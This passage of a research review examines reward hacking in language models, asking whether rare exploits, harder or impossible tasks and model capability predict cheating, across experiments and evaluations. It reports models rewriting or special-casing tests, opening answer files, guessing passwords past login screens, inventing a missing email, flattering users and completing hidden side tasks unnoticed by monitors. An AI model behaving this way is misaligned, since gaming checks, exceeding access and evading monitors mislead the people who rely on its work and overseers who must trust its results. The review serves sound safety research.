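An exploit may also be rare because the model doesn't know about it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) told a language model about exploits, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, before training it on coding tasks, and the model learned to use them. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS.

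Training all four models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts describing three ways to cheat on coding tests raised the share of answers to general questions about reward hacking that mentioned these methods from 0–7% to 25–30%. But the training hardly made the models use the exploits. Without a hint in the prompt, they hacked very rarely, while models not trained on the documents never did.

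During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models reliably learned to hack in two runs each, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt described the exploits and included an instruction not to hack, all four models still learned to do so under most settings. Knowledge of the exploits can therefore be enough for a model to learn to hack, but the same documents did not affect every model in the same way. The two families are hard to compare directly because the Olmo models started from checkpoints without the usual final stages of training, while OpenAI had already put the GPT-OSS models through them.

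Examples of cheating can affect how soon hacking starts, how far it spreads, and perhaps which exploit a model finds. When Khalifa and colleagues included cheating in 5% of the fine-tuning examples, hacking by Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% in later reinforcement learning. With cheating in 10% or 20% of the examples, it reached roughly 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned to hack only after fine-tuning on such examples, almost always rewrote the tests, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned without them, always changed the puzzle's target. The two models differ in other ways, so the examples may not fully explain why their exploits differed.

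#### Models that were slow to hack

In *Investigating reward hacking*, a post by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, researchers wanted Qwen3 models to learn to hack, but the models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The environment had about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, with clues to the exploits in the problem descriptions. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts to solve the problem that passed weak tests.

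The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

Qwen models do learn to hack in some environments. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of outputs before training, but hacking took over in every run within about 80 to 100 steps. That environment had a single loophole that worked on every problem, so each successful hack reinforced the same behavior. With 26 types of exploit, reinforcing one may not make the others much more common unless the model learns a general habit of looking for them. GPT-OSS generalized readily in EleutherAI's tests but did not learn to hack from documents alone in Golechha and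 colleagues' experiments. Hacking seems to depend more on the combination of model family and environment than on the model family alone.

### Does exploit rarity predict speed, occurrence or neither?

How rare an exploit is predicts fairly well how quickly it takes hold when the task, the training method and the exploit's reward stay the same. Rarity is less useful for predicting whether a rare exploit will take hold before a run ends, because that also depends on the training setup.

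| Exploit | Expected number per step at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden word "Forgotten" | 10 | half of outputs after 11 steps |
| Hidden word "Tuesday" | 0.2 | 48% of outputs after 100 steps |
| Replacing the tests, Qwen3-4B | 0.2, including failed attempts | took over in all runs within about 100 steps |
| Fooling a judge, without seeding | less than 0.03 | none took hold in 300 steps |

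In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, yet an expected 0.2 per step was enough in two other experiments. The learning rate may explain much of the difference. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times as high as Lyu and colleagues did, so each rewarded output could have changed the policy much more. An exploit that is too rare to take hold in one setup may therefore take hold in another.

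Developers would also have to measure very low rates. In a later study of GPT-OSS 20B, EleutherAI tried to estimate them with fewer samples. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, ordinary sampling found exploits in about 0.03% of outputs, but the method's estimate was about 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so the method missed the usual way they arose. The model was learning from examples of exploits rather than from reward, but rare hacks in reinforcement learning could also start by accident.

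A delay can still prevent hacking if the exploit is a substitute for solving the problem. If the model learns to solve most problems before the exploit becomes common, the exploit no longer earns more than the average output. A delay protects less against an exploit that adds a bonus to the reward for solving the problem, because the bonus can keep raising the reward after the model has learned the task.

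## Tests of trained models on tasks of increasing difficulty

Researchers can also give a finished model tasks that contain a loophole and count how often it cheats. The model's weights stay fixed, so these tests show when it exploits the loophole instead of doing the task as intended, but not how training produced that behavior. The same model attempts the easy and the hard tasks, so extra cheating on the hard ones can't come from extra training.

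The results still matter for training, because further training would start from the hacking rate that such a test measures. A higher rate on hard tasks need not mean that failure has become more likely to lead to cheating. Suppose a model always tries honestly first, succeeds with probability p, and cheats with probability c if it fails. Its hacking rate is

(1 − p) · c.

With c = 30%, the rate is 3% on a task the model solves nine times in ten and 27% on one it solves one time in ten. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes coding agents that behaved roughly like this. They usually began honestly and searched the project's history for the finished solution once they got stuck, mostly on the harder problems.

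### Harder versions of the same game

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, five models played three games at five levels of difficulty, ten times per level. Each game had two planted loopholes: a file containing the solution, and a bug that a model could find by reading the game's source code.

| Game | What changed | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle (guessing a five-letter word) | guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
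| Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of disks) | disks | 3 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle (sliding numbered tiles into order) | random moves used to shuffle the board | 5 | 50 |

Hacking rose steadily with difficulty for most combinations of model and game. With ten games per level, an observed rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change from any one level to the next.

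Wordle gives the clearest evidence. Allowing fewer guesses makes winning less likely without making the honest game longer, so the model doesn't get extra turns to notice a loophole. In one game with two guesses, a model read the source code and found that the game filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to use this bug, then opened the answer file instead. It did all this before its first guess, so it was reacting to how hard it expected the game to be rather than to having failed.

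In Tower of Hanoi, difficulty also changes how many moves the exploit saves. The shortest honest solution takes 7 moves at the easiest level, with three disks, and 127 at the hardest, with seven. The planted bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which reduces these numbers to 5 and 13, saving 2 and 114 moves. A model that could solve every level might still prefer the bug on the harder ones, especially if it is prompted to win quickly, as in the paper's example prompt.

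Ambiguous instructions may also explain some of the hacking. The example prompt gave the model access to the user's files and did not forbid opening any of them, but the test counted opening the solution file as a hack. Prompts that explicitly banned hacking reduced it in all five models but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect.

In the Wordle test that varied only how well the solution file was hidden, models also hacked less often when the file was harder to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always hacked when the prompt gave the file's location, and never when they had to look for it.

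### Do longer tasks just offer more chances to cheat?

All 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* hacked more on the hard variants of its tasks. The hard variants had up to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. They also took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and each call gives a model another chance to come across a loophole.

To estimate how much this could explain, suppose a model has the same small chance of starting a hack at every tool call. If it hacks in a fraction s of standard tasks, it should hack in 1 − (1 − s)^(23/12) of hard ones.

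| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Hard tasks, expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

Length alone could explain the whole increase in hacking for the models that hacked most. For the models that rarely hacked on standard tasks, the increase was larger than length predicts, so something else about the hard variants may have affected them. This check is rough because the tool-call figures are medians over successful honest runs, and the increases for individual models that started near zero were not statistically significant.

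The exploits may also not have been equally easy to find. The hard variants contained more decoy files, which can reveal information about the grading. The benchmark's hardened version removes both decoys and cached answers for this reason.

The benchmark also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Hacking jumped at five steps, whereas it should have risen smoothly with length if only the number of chances to hack mattered. The fifth step was the first that the model could not check for itself, for example because the grader used hidden data. Models may therefore hack more when they cannot tell whether honest work has succeeded, even if the work is not especially hard. The evidence is weak, because each model ran only five chains per length, so the average hacking rate of 8.1% at five steps amounts to about five chains out of 65.

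Models sometimes hack tasks that they can complete honestly. In one task, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a log, which takes about eight tool calls. It instead found a metadata file that listed them and copied them in two calls. When the file was not available, o3 completed the task honestly.

The models' earlier training seems to have mattered more than task difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a pretrained model, but R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from example answers. R1-Zero hacked in 13.9% of standard tasks, while V3 hacked in only 3.9% of hard ones. Their training after pretraining differed in several ways, so reinforcement learning alone may not explain the gap.

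### When honest success is impossible

At the extreme, a task has no honest solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the tests of existing coding problems contradict the written specification, either by changing the expected result of one test or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. In the main experiments, they told models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating.

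On problems from real software projects, with one test changed so that no honest solution could pass, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 48% and o3 in 39%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of self-contained programming problems, which it attempted without tools. Honest success was impossible on those problems too, so its rarity cannot explain the difference.

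Zhong and colleagues also found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of problems that had originally been easier. Honest success was impossible on all of these versions, so the original difficulty could only affect how hard it was to cheat. Unless a model edits the tests, a successful cheat still has to pass all the unchanged ones, which takes a good understanding of the code. Exploits that worked were therefore probably rarer on the harder problems, which would reconcile the finding with the rarity claim.

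#### Instructions and feedback

With the loosest prompt, models had to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that passed by special-casing the faulty test broke one instruction to obey another, so doing so is weaker evidence of cheating than the same behavior under the strict prompt.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave newer models similar problems, along with an explicit rule against cheating. In some experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions, including whether the system had accepted each one. In every row of the table, honest success was impossible before and after the change.

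| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and alert a human | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and alert a human | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| A sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% (4 of 68) | 44% (30 of 68) |
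| One accepted cheat by a teammate in the record | GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

The comparison in the fifth row is imperfect, because the agents that saw the sentence worked alone, while the others belonged to teams whose record was still empty. Even so, small changes in wording or context had larger effects than the effect of difficulty in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

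A grader can encourage cheating by giving no credit for a useful honest answer. Without the option to stop, an agent that correctly identified the faulty test still had to keep submitting code and kept failing. GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less when they were given the option, but Claude Opus 4.1's behavior changed far less, so the lack of an honest alternative does not explain all the cheating.

Agents also cheated more after learning that honest work was failing. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% cheated when they could see that six honest teammates had failed, compared with none when the record was empty. Zhong and colleagues found that cheating rose from 33% to 38% when models could submit several times and see which tests had failed. A model's estimate of its chances may therefore affect its choice more directly than its real success rate. Researchers testing the rarity claim should record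 whether the model could tell that a task was hard.

Zhong and colleagues also limited access to the tests. Hiding them reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but models then solved fewer of the original problems. Making the tests read-only avoided this drop in performance and worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. With read-only tests, models could still write code that recognized particular tests.

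### Why a task with no signal drew little cheating

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite pattern. Seven agents built prediction models from tables of invented data and tried to improve their scores on a public test set. Each task had a shortcut that worked on the public test set but not on a hidden one. Language models judged whether each agent had hacked the score.

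| Task | What honest work can learn | Shortcut | Runs judged as hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | a pattern that explains 40% of the variation | average the training values for the same user or device | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | a pattern that explains part of the variation | copy the value of an almost identical training example | 72.5% |
| No signal | nothing, because the labels are coin flips | fit the labels of the public test set | 16.3% |

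If inability alone drove hacking, the task with no signal should have produced the most. But the tasks also offered different shortcuts, and those differences could easily outweigh the effect of inability. Averaging past values for the same user is an ordinary modeling technique, and a standard nearest-neighbor method would exploit near-duplicates without anyone intending it to. The basic prompt forbade neither. To hack the no-signal task, an agent had to use labels that the instructions explicitly forbade, or try many models and keep the one that scored best by chance.

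The shortcuts also differ in how much they improve the score. On the entity-overlap task, the shortcut reduces the typical error by about a third compared with the best honest model, and on the near-duplicate task it reduces the error almost to zero. On the no-signal task, luck helps much less when the test set is large. The best of 100 random models would score about 28 percentage points above chance on 20 test examples, but only 0.9 points above chance on 20,000.

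Agents also misused the labels more often than the 16.3% figure indicates. Many read them to compare candidate models, but the judges did not count this unless the leak affected the submitted solution. The two judges disagreed more on this task than on the others, with one finding hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

The comparison therefore does not test the rarity claim, since that would require keeping the exploit the same. It does show that difficulty is a poor predictor of hacking across tasks with different exploits. The two tasks with the most hacking both had a real pattern to learn, and the shortcut raised the score above what that pattern alone allowed, as the bonuses did in the training experiments.

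#### Changing the amount of data

Comparing results by dataset size is closer to a fair test. Across all three tasks, hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn. At the smallest size, the near-duplicate task has 50 features but only 20 distinct training examples, apart from small variations, so an agent can hardly learn the pattern.

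This would support the rarity claim, but the overall figures mix two effects. On the no-signal task, more data reduces the benefit of luck, but there is still nothing to learn. On the entity-overlap task, hacking did not fall as the dataset grew, perhaps because the shortcut remained the easiest way to get a high score.

Pilot runs by Prasad and colleagues are more direct evidence against a simple link between difficulty and hacking. They asked five agents to improve the training of a small language model, then reduced the computing time and set targets the agents could not reach. The researchers saw no clear cheating, but there were few runs. The score was also continuous, so an agent could always make a little honest progress by adjusting a setting. Tasks that record only success or failure do not offer this alternative to cheating.

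### Honest failures that look like hacking

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap, but a program that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones may just be incomplete.

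The gap grew with the size of the program. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Deliberate exploits were rare, and much more of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not share the information needed for complex queries.

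The trend with size is therefore mainly evidence that agents struggle to build large programs. Weaker models had larger gaps, as expected if inability was the main cause. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could do more of the work once the tests checked for it. On the C compiler task, however, the gap rose by 25 points.

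That task also produced the clearest exploit. While searching for better programs, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a program that recognized the visible test inputs and returned stored results. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept it over the earlier, incomplete compiler because its visible score was higher.

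The paper's appendix includes an earlier study of GPU programs, in which the public score was the speed of a single component and the real goal was faster training of a whole model. The gap between the agents' success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100. More optimization widened the gap without changing the agents' weights, which fits the part of the travel claim that holds within a single task. Some of the gap probably comes from components too minor to speed up the whole model.

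### What a measured success rate would add

To separate these causes, researchers need to know how often each model solves each task when the loophole is closed, which is p in the formula (1 − p) · c. For example, if a model hacks in 5% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, researchers can't tell how much each cause contributed to the increase without knowing p for both groups of tasks.

| Success with the loophole closed, easy tasks | Success with the loophole closed, hard tasks | Hacks per honest failure, easy tasks | Hacks per honest failure, hard tasks |
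|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.5 | 1.7 |

In the first row, hacking rises only because the model fails more often, and the chance that a failure leads to cheating stays the same. In the second row, the model hacks more often than it would fail, so it must be cheating on some tasks it could have solved, perhaps because cheating takes less effort or the prompt is unclear.

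Researchers can't get p by dropping the runs in which a model cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports a win rate for games in which the model didn't hack, but this rate would be too high if models cheat mostly in games they would otherwise lose, as they may. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

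A low hacking rate can also mean that a model barely attempted the task. In *BAITBENCH*, 99 of Kimi K2.5's 178 runs contained no recorded experiments. The model hacked in 20.8% of all its runs, but in 46.8% of the runs with at least one recorded experiment.

Researchers would also need to record separately how often a model finds the loophole and how often it uses it. They could then compare tasks of the same length with different success rates, and tasks with the same success rate but different lengths. Wordle would be a good place to start, because changing the number of guesses allowed alters the success rate without changing the loophole, which takes no turns to find.

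## What developers and evaluators have observed in frontier models

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not separate cheating from honest ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts where Sol cheated.

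| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each row is based on a different assumption about how Sol would have done without the shortcuts, from always failing in the first row to always succeeding in the last. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

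After METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, so it must have detected cheating in every run on them. This fits the rarity claim, but longer tasks also give a model more chances to find a loophole, and METR's summary doesn't include cheating rates for short tasks for comparison.

### Hard and impossible tasks

The prompt can also affect how often a model cheats. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a METR result from June 2025 in which a model hacked in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and the rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts per prompt. If so, the increase is three attempts and could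 be chance.

Rogero also cites METR's report covering February and March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. Rogero adds that METR, like *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models that behave well on standard tasks may hack on harder ones. The 80% figure alone doesn't support this, because it isn't compared with a rate on easier versions of the same tasks.

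The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string by attacking a simulated system within set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models broke the rules at least sometimes, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The most striking case in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* came from a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. This is an example of hacking when honest success was impossible, but it is a single case that AISI picked because it was extreme.

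Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes some of its test tasks impossible on purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos Preview in a system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. One test used coding problems with no honest solution. Another used ordinary computer tasks that could not succeed as requested, such as forwarding an email that did not exist. The right response was to tell the user, but models sometimes wrote the missing email themselves and forwarded it. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card, lists these hacking rates:

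| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | no extra instruction | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding | discourages hacking | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use | neutral | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Computer use | discourages hacking | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The notes don't include the number of runs, but all four coding rates match whole counts out of 40. If each rate came from 40 runs, the gap between 37.5% and 45.0% would be three runs.

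Anthropic reports both tests only for impossible tasks, so we can't tell from them how much the impossibility adds to hacking. Adding a solvable version would not always help. A model has no reason to invent an email that is already in the inbox, so this hack would disappear for a reason that has little to do with rarity. A better comparison would use a loophole that works equally well on the solvable and impossible versions, such as unit tests the model can edit.

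Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Mythos Preview offers some evidence from ordinary work. The model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, most often when it lacked the access it needed for a task or when a bug or an outage blocked it. In these cases the model had no honest way to complete the task, but these are also the cases where a model has a restriction to get around.

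### Shortcuts that earned reward during training

Developers can also look for hacking while a model is still in training, which outsiders can't do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an error in a small share of the computer-use training tasks, which opened with a login screen but didn't provide a password. A model couldn't complete these tasks honestly and could earn reward only by getting past the login, so training favored guessing common passwords.

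Anthropic then gave its models new tasks with a login screen and no password. Every production model it tested tried to obtain access in every run. Anthropic concludes that the habit had generalized beyond the faulty tasks. That is plausible, but the test can't show how much of the behavior came from training on the faulty tasks, because all the models did it. It would help to compare them with a model that had never trained on those tasks.

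In coding tasks, hacking that earned reward was rare. Anthropic had another model look for episodes in which Mythos 5.1 tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. About 0.06% of episodes contained a successful attempt, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Across the recent models Anthropic compared, 20% to 28% of episodes contained an attempt, successful or not.

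The rate for Mythos 5.1 also stayed roughly stable throughout training. This is surprising because rare hacks often took over in the experiments with planted loopholes. One likely reason is that when the model finds the answer to a coding task somewhere outside the task, that answer doesn't help with the next one, unlike an exploit that works on every problem. Mythos 5.1 may also have solved enough of the tasks honestly that cheating added little reward. Anthropic could test this second explanation by grouping its training tasks by how often the model solved them at the start, and comparing how rewarded cheating changed in each group.

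The choice of tasks can affect the hacking rate more than the choice of model. Anthropic used the same detector to look for misuse of passwords and other credentials by Mythos 5.1 on two sets of training tasks. It flagged no episodes on a fixed set of older tasks, but 0.43% of episodes across the full training mix, which included newer ones. Developers don't assign tasks to models at random, and a new model usually trains on new tasks, so a difference between its overall hacking rate and an earlier model's may come largely from the tasks.

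Definitions differ just as much. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found attempts to get around network restrictions and download helpful data in 0.05% of training episodes. The later coding review found a rate of attempts at least 400 times higher, mostly because the two reviews looked for different things. Rates are comparable only when the same detector has scored the same tasks.

### Reward errors with good behavior within reach

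A reward can reinforce unintended behavior even when the model can easily do what its developers want. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for "Nerdy", an optional playful personality in ChatGPT.

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with these words higher.

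The developers wanted playful language, and the reward used creature words as a proxy for it. Language models can easily produce playful language, so this target was close to the base distribution. The creature words worked as a bonus, like the hidden words in Prime Intellect's experiments, because an answer that was already correct, playful and well written could still score higher if it mentioned a goblin.

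The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which training rewarded some outputs with creature words, the model produced more of them, and developers then used model outputs as examples for further fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins in its fine-tuning data.

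This loop makes it hard to interpret how far training has moved a model. Each new round can start from a model that already has more of the habit, so the KL divergence within any one round may be small even if the habit has grown a lot over several rounds. The exploit also becomes more common with each round. Users could count the goblins, but only OpenAI could check which reward favored them.

#### A reward for pleasing users

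On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

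In a hypothetical example, a balanced answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.6 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9.

| Weight of primary reward | Weight of user feedback | Balanced answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Changing the weights reverses the order, although the base policy still produces each answer as often as before. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.01, the 0.06-point advantage in the second row would multiply the odds of the flattering answer by e⁶, or about 400. Even if the balanced answer were 20 times as common as the flattering one under the base policy, the optimal policy would produce the flattering answer about 95% of the time.

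The earlier version of GPT-4o gave balanced answers more often, which shows that a similar training process could produce them. That version was not necessarily the base policy for this update, since OpenAI says it starts the training for each update from a pretrained model.

Distance from the proxy's data probably wasn't the main problem either. The ratings came from real ChatGPT users, and users in a small trial liked the new version. The ratings may have predicted quite accurately what people would approve of in the moment, which isn't the same as what is good for them. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A trial that measures the same kind of approval can't reveal this error. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model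 anyway.

The two cases show that reward hacking can occur without a distant target. They don't count against the rarity claim, because OpenAI did not train on the same flawed rewards with a harder target, so we don't know whether that would have led to more hacking or less.

### Do stronger models hack more?

A stronger model can do more tasks honestly, but it can also find more exploits. For a model that always tries honestly first, the hacking rate (1 − p) · c can be split further into

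(1 − p) · f · u,

where p is still the chance of honest success, and c, the chance of cheating after a failure, is now the chance f of finding a working exploit times the chance u of using it. The numbers below are invented.

| Model and tasks | p | f | u | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, original tasks | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Stronger model, original tasks | 90% | 60% | 50% | 3% |
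| Stronger model, harder tasks | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% |

The stronger model hacks less than the weaker one on the original tasks, but three times as much when each is given tasks it solves half the time. Evaluators tend to replace tasks that have become too easy, so they could see hacking rise with capability even if hacking fell on every fixed set of tasks.

Rogero calls the evidence on capability mixed, but some of the studies in the review measure different parts of this formula. In *ImpossibleBench*, p is zero for every model, so the result depends only on whether a model finds and uses exploits. More capable models generally hacked more, though Claude models were an exception. In *SpecBench*, more capable models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, but those gaps mostly reflected programming ability rather than cheating, so the two results are compatible.

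Rogero also cites a June 2026 report in which Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. In 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of real software problems, an auditor model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from looking up a known answer. The model might have been able to solve some of these problems itself, so p would not necessarily explain the hacking.

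Anthropic has more direct evidence that stronger models find more exploits. It used older models to check its computer-use training tasks for loopholes, and newer models later found some that the older ones had missed. Anthropic adds that weaker models find more loopholes when given much more computing time and better instructions. So f depends on how hard a model searches as well as how capable it is.

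Willingness to use exploits seems to vary a lot between models and does not simply follow capability. On Anthropic's impossible tasks, Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6, a weaker model. Neither model could solve these tasks honestly, so a greater ability to solve them can't explain the difference. Mythos Preview was presumably no worse at finding exploits, so the most likely explanation is that it was less willing to use them. The evidence is strongest for computer use, where the difference was larger.

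AISI found no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity tests either, and concludes that the details of each model's training matter a great deal. In *Why Do Models Task Game*, models that cheated more as agents also tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as those about software that doesn't exist. This correlation suggests a general tendency to produce what looks like success, though a shared cause such as the developer's priorities could also explain it.

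Falling rates may also reflect worse detection. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. Anthropic found that, in some tests, Mythos 5.1 was better than all the other models it tried at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was so overt. It would worry more if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

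A model's measured capability can depend on whether it cheats. By METR's usual method, Sol's time horizon is roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer. This method counts cheating as failure, so if two models have the same underlying ability, the one that cheats on tasks it could have solved gets the lower score. A graph of hacking against time horizon could therefore show models with longer time horizons hacking less, even if ability had no effect on hacking.

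## Fine-tuning models towards knowledge and skills they lack

Developers can also use *supervised fine-tuning* to push a model towards a distant target without scoring its outputs. They adjust the model to make a set of example texts more probable. The model produces no outputs of its own during this training, so it can't find an exploit and have it reinforced. It may still learn the style of a good answer without the content. That resembles reward hacking, but it is reward hacking only if someone also trains or selects models on a score that the style raises.

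### Copying a stronger chatbot

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers did not measure how familiar each training example was to the base models, so the clearest sign of distance is the gap between those models and ChatGPT on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

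| Fine-tuning data | Score of 7B model | Score of 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation model learned ChatGPT's style almost completely from the broad data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time.

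Some of the changes in score may come from format. The test requires an exact match, so a chatty answer can fail even if it contains the right fact. The targeted data also taught the models to answer briefly. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the format of such tests.

Nobody trained these models on the crowd workers' ratings, so this wasn't reward hacking. But a developer who used the ratings to choose between models would be optimizing a proxy that can score confident errors highly.

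More recent work shows that imitation can pass on more than style. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that its developers had fine-tuned on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It solved more problems than its base model when both had the same number of attempts, however large that number was. Worked solutions may transfer better than chat answers because they show each step. These solutions also focused on one kind of skill, like the targeted data in the table.

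### Training on facts the model did not know

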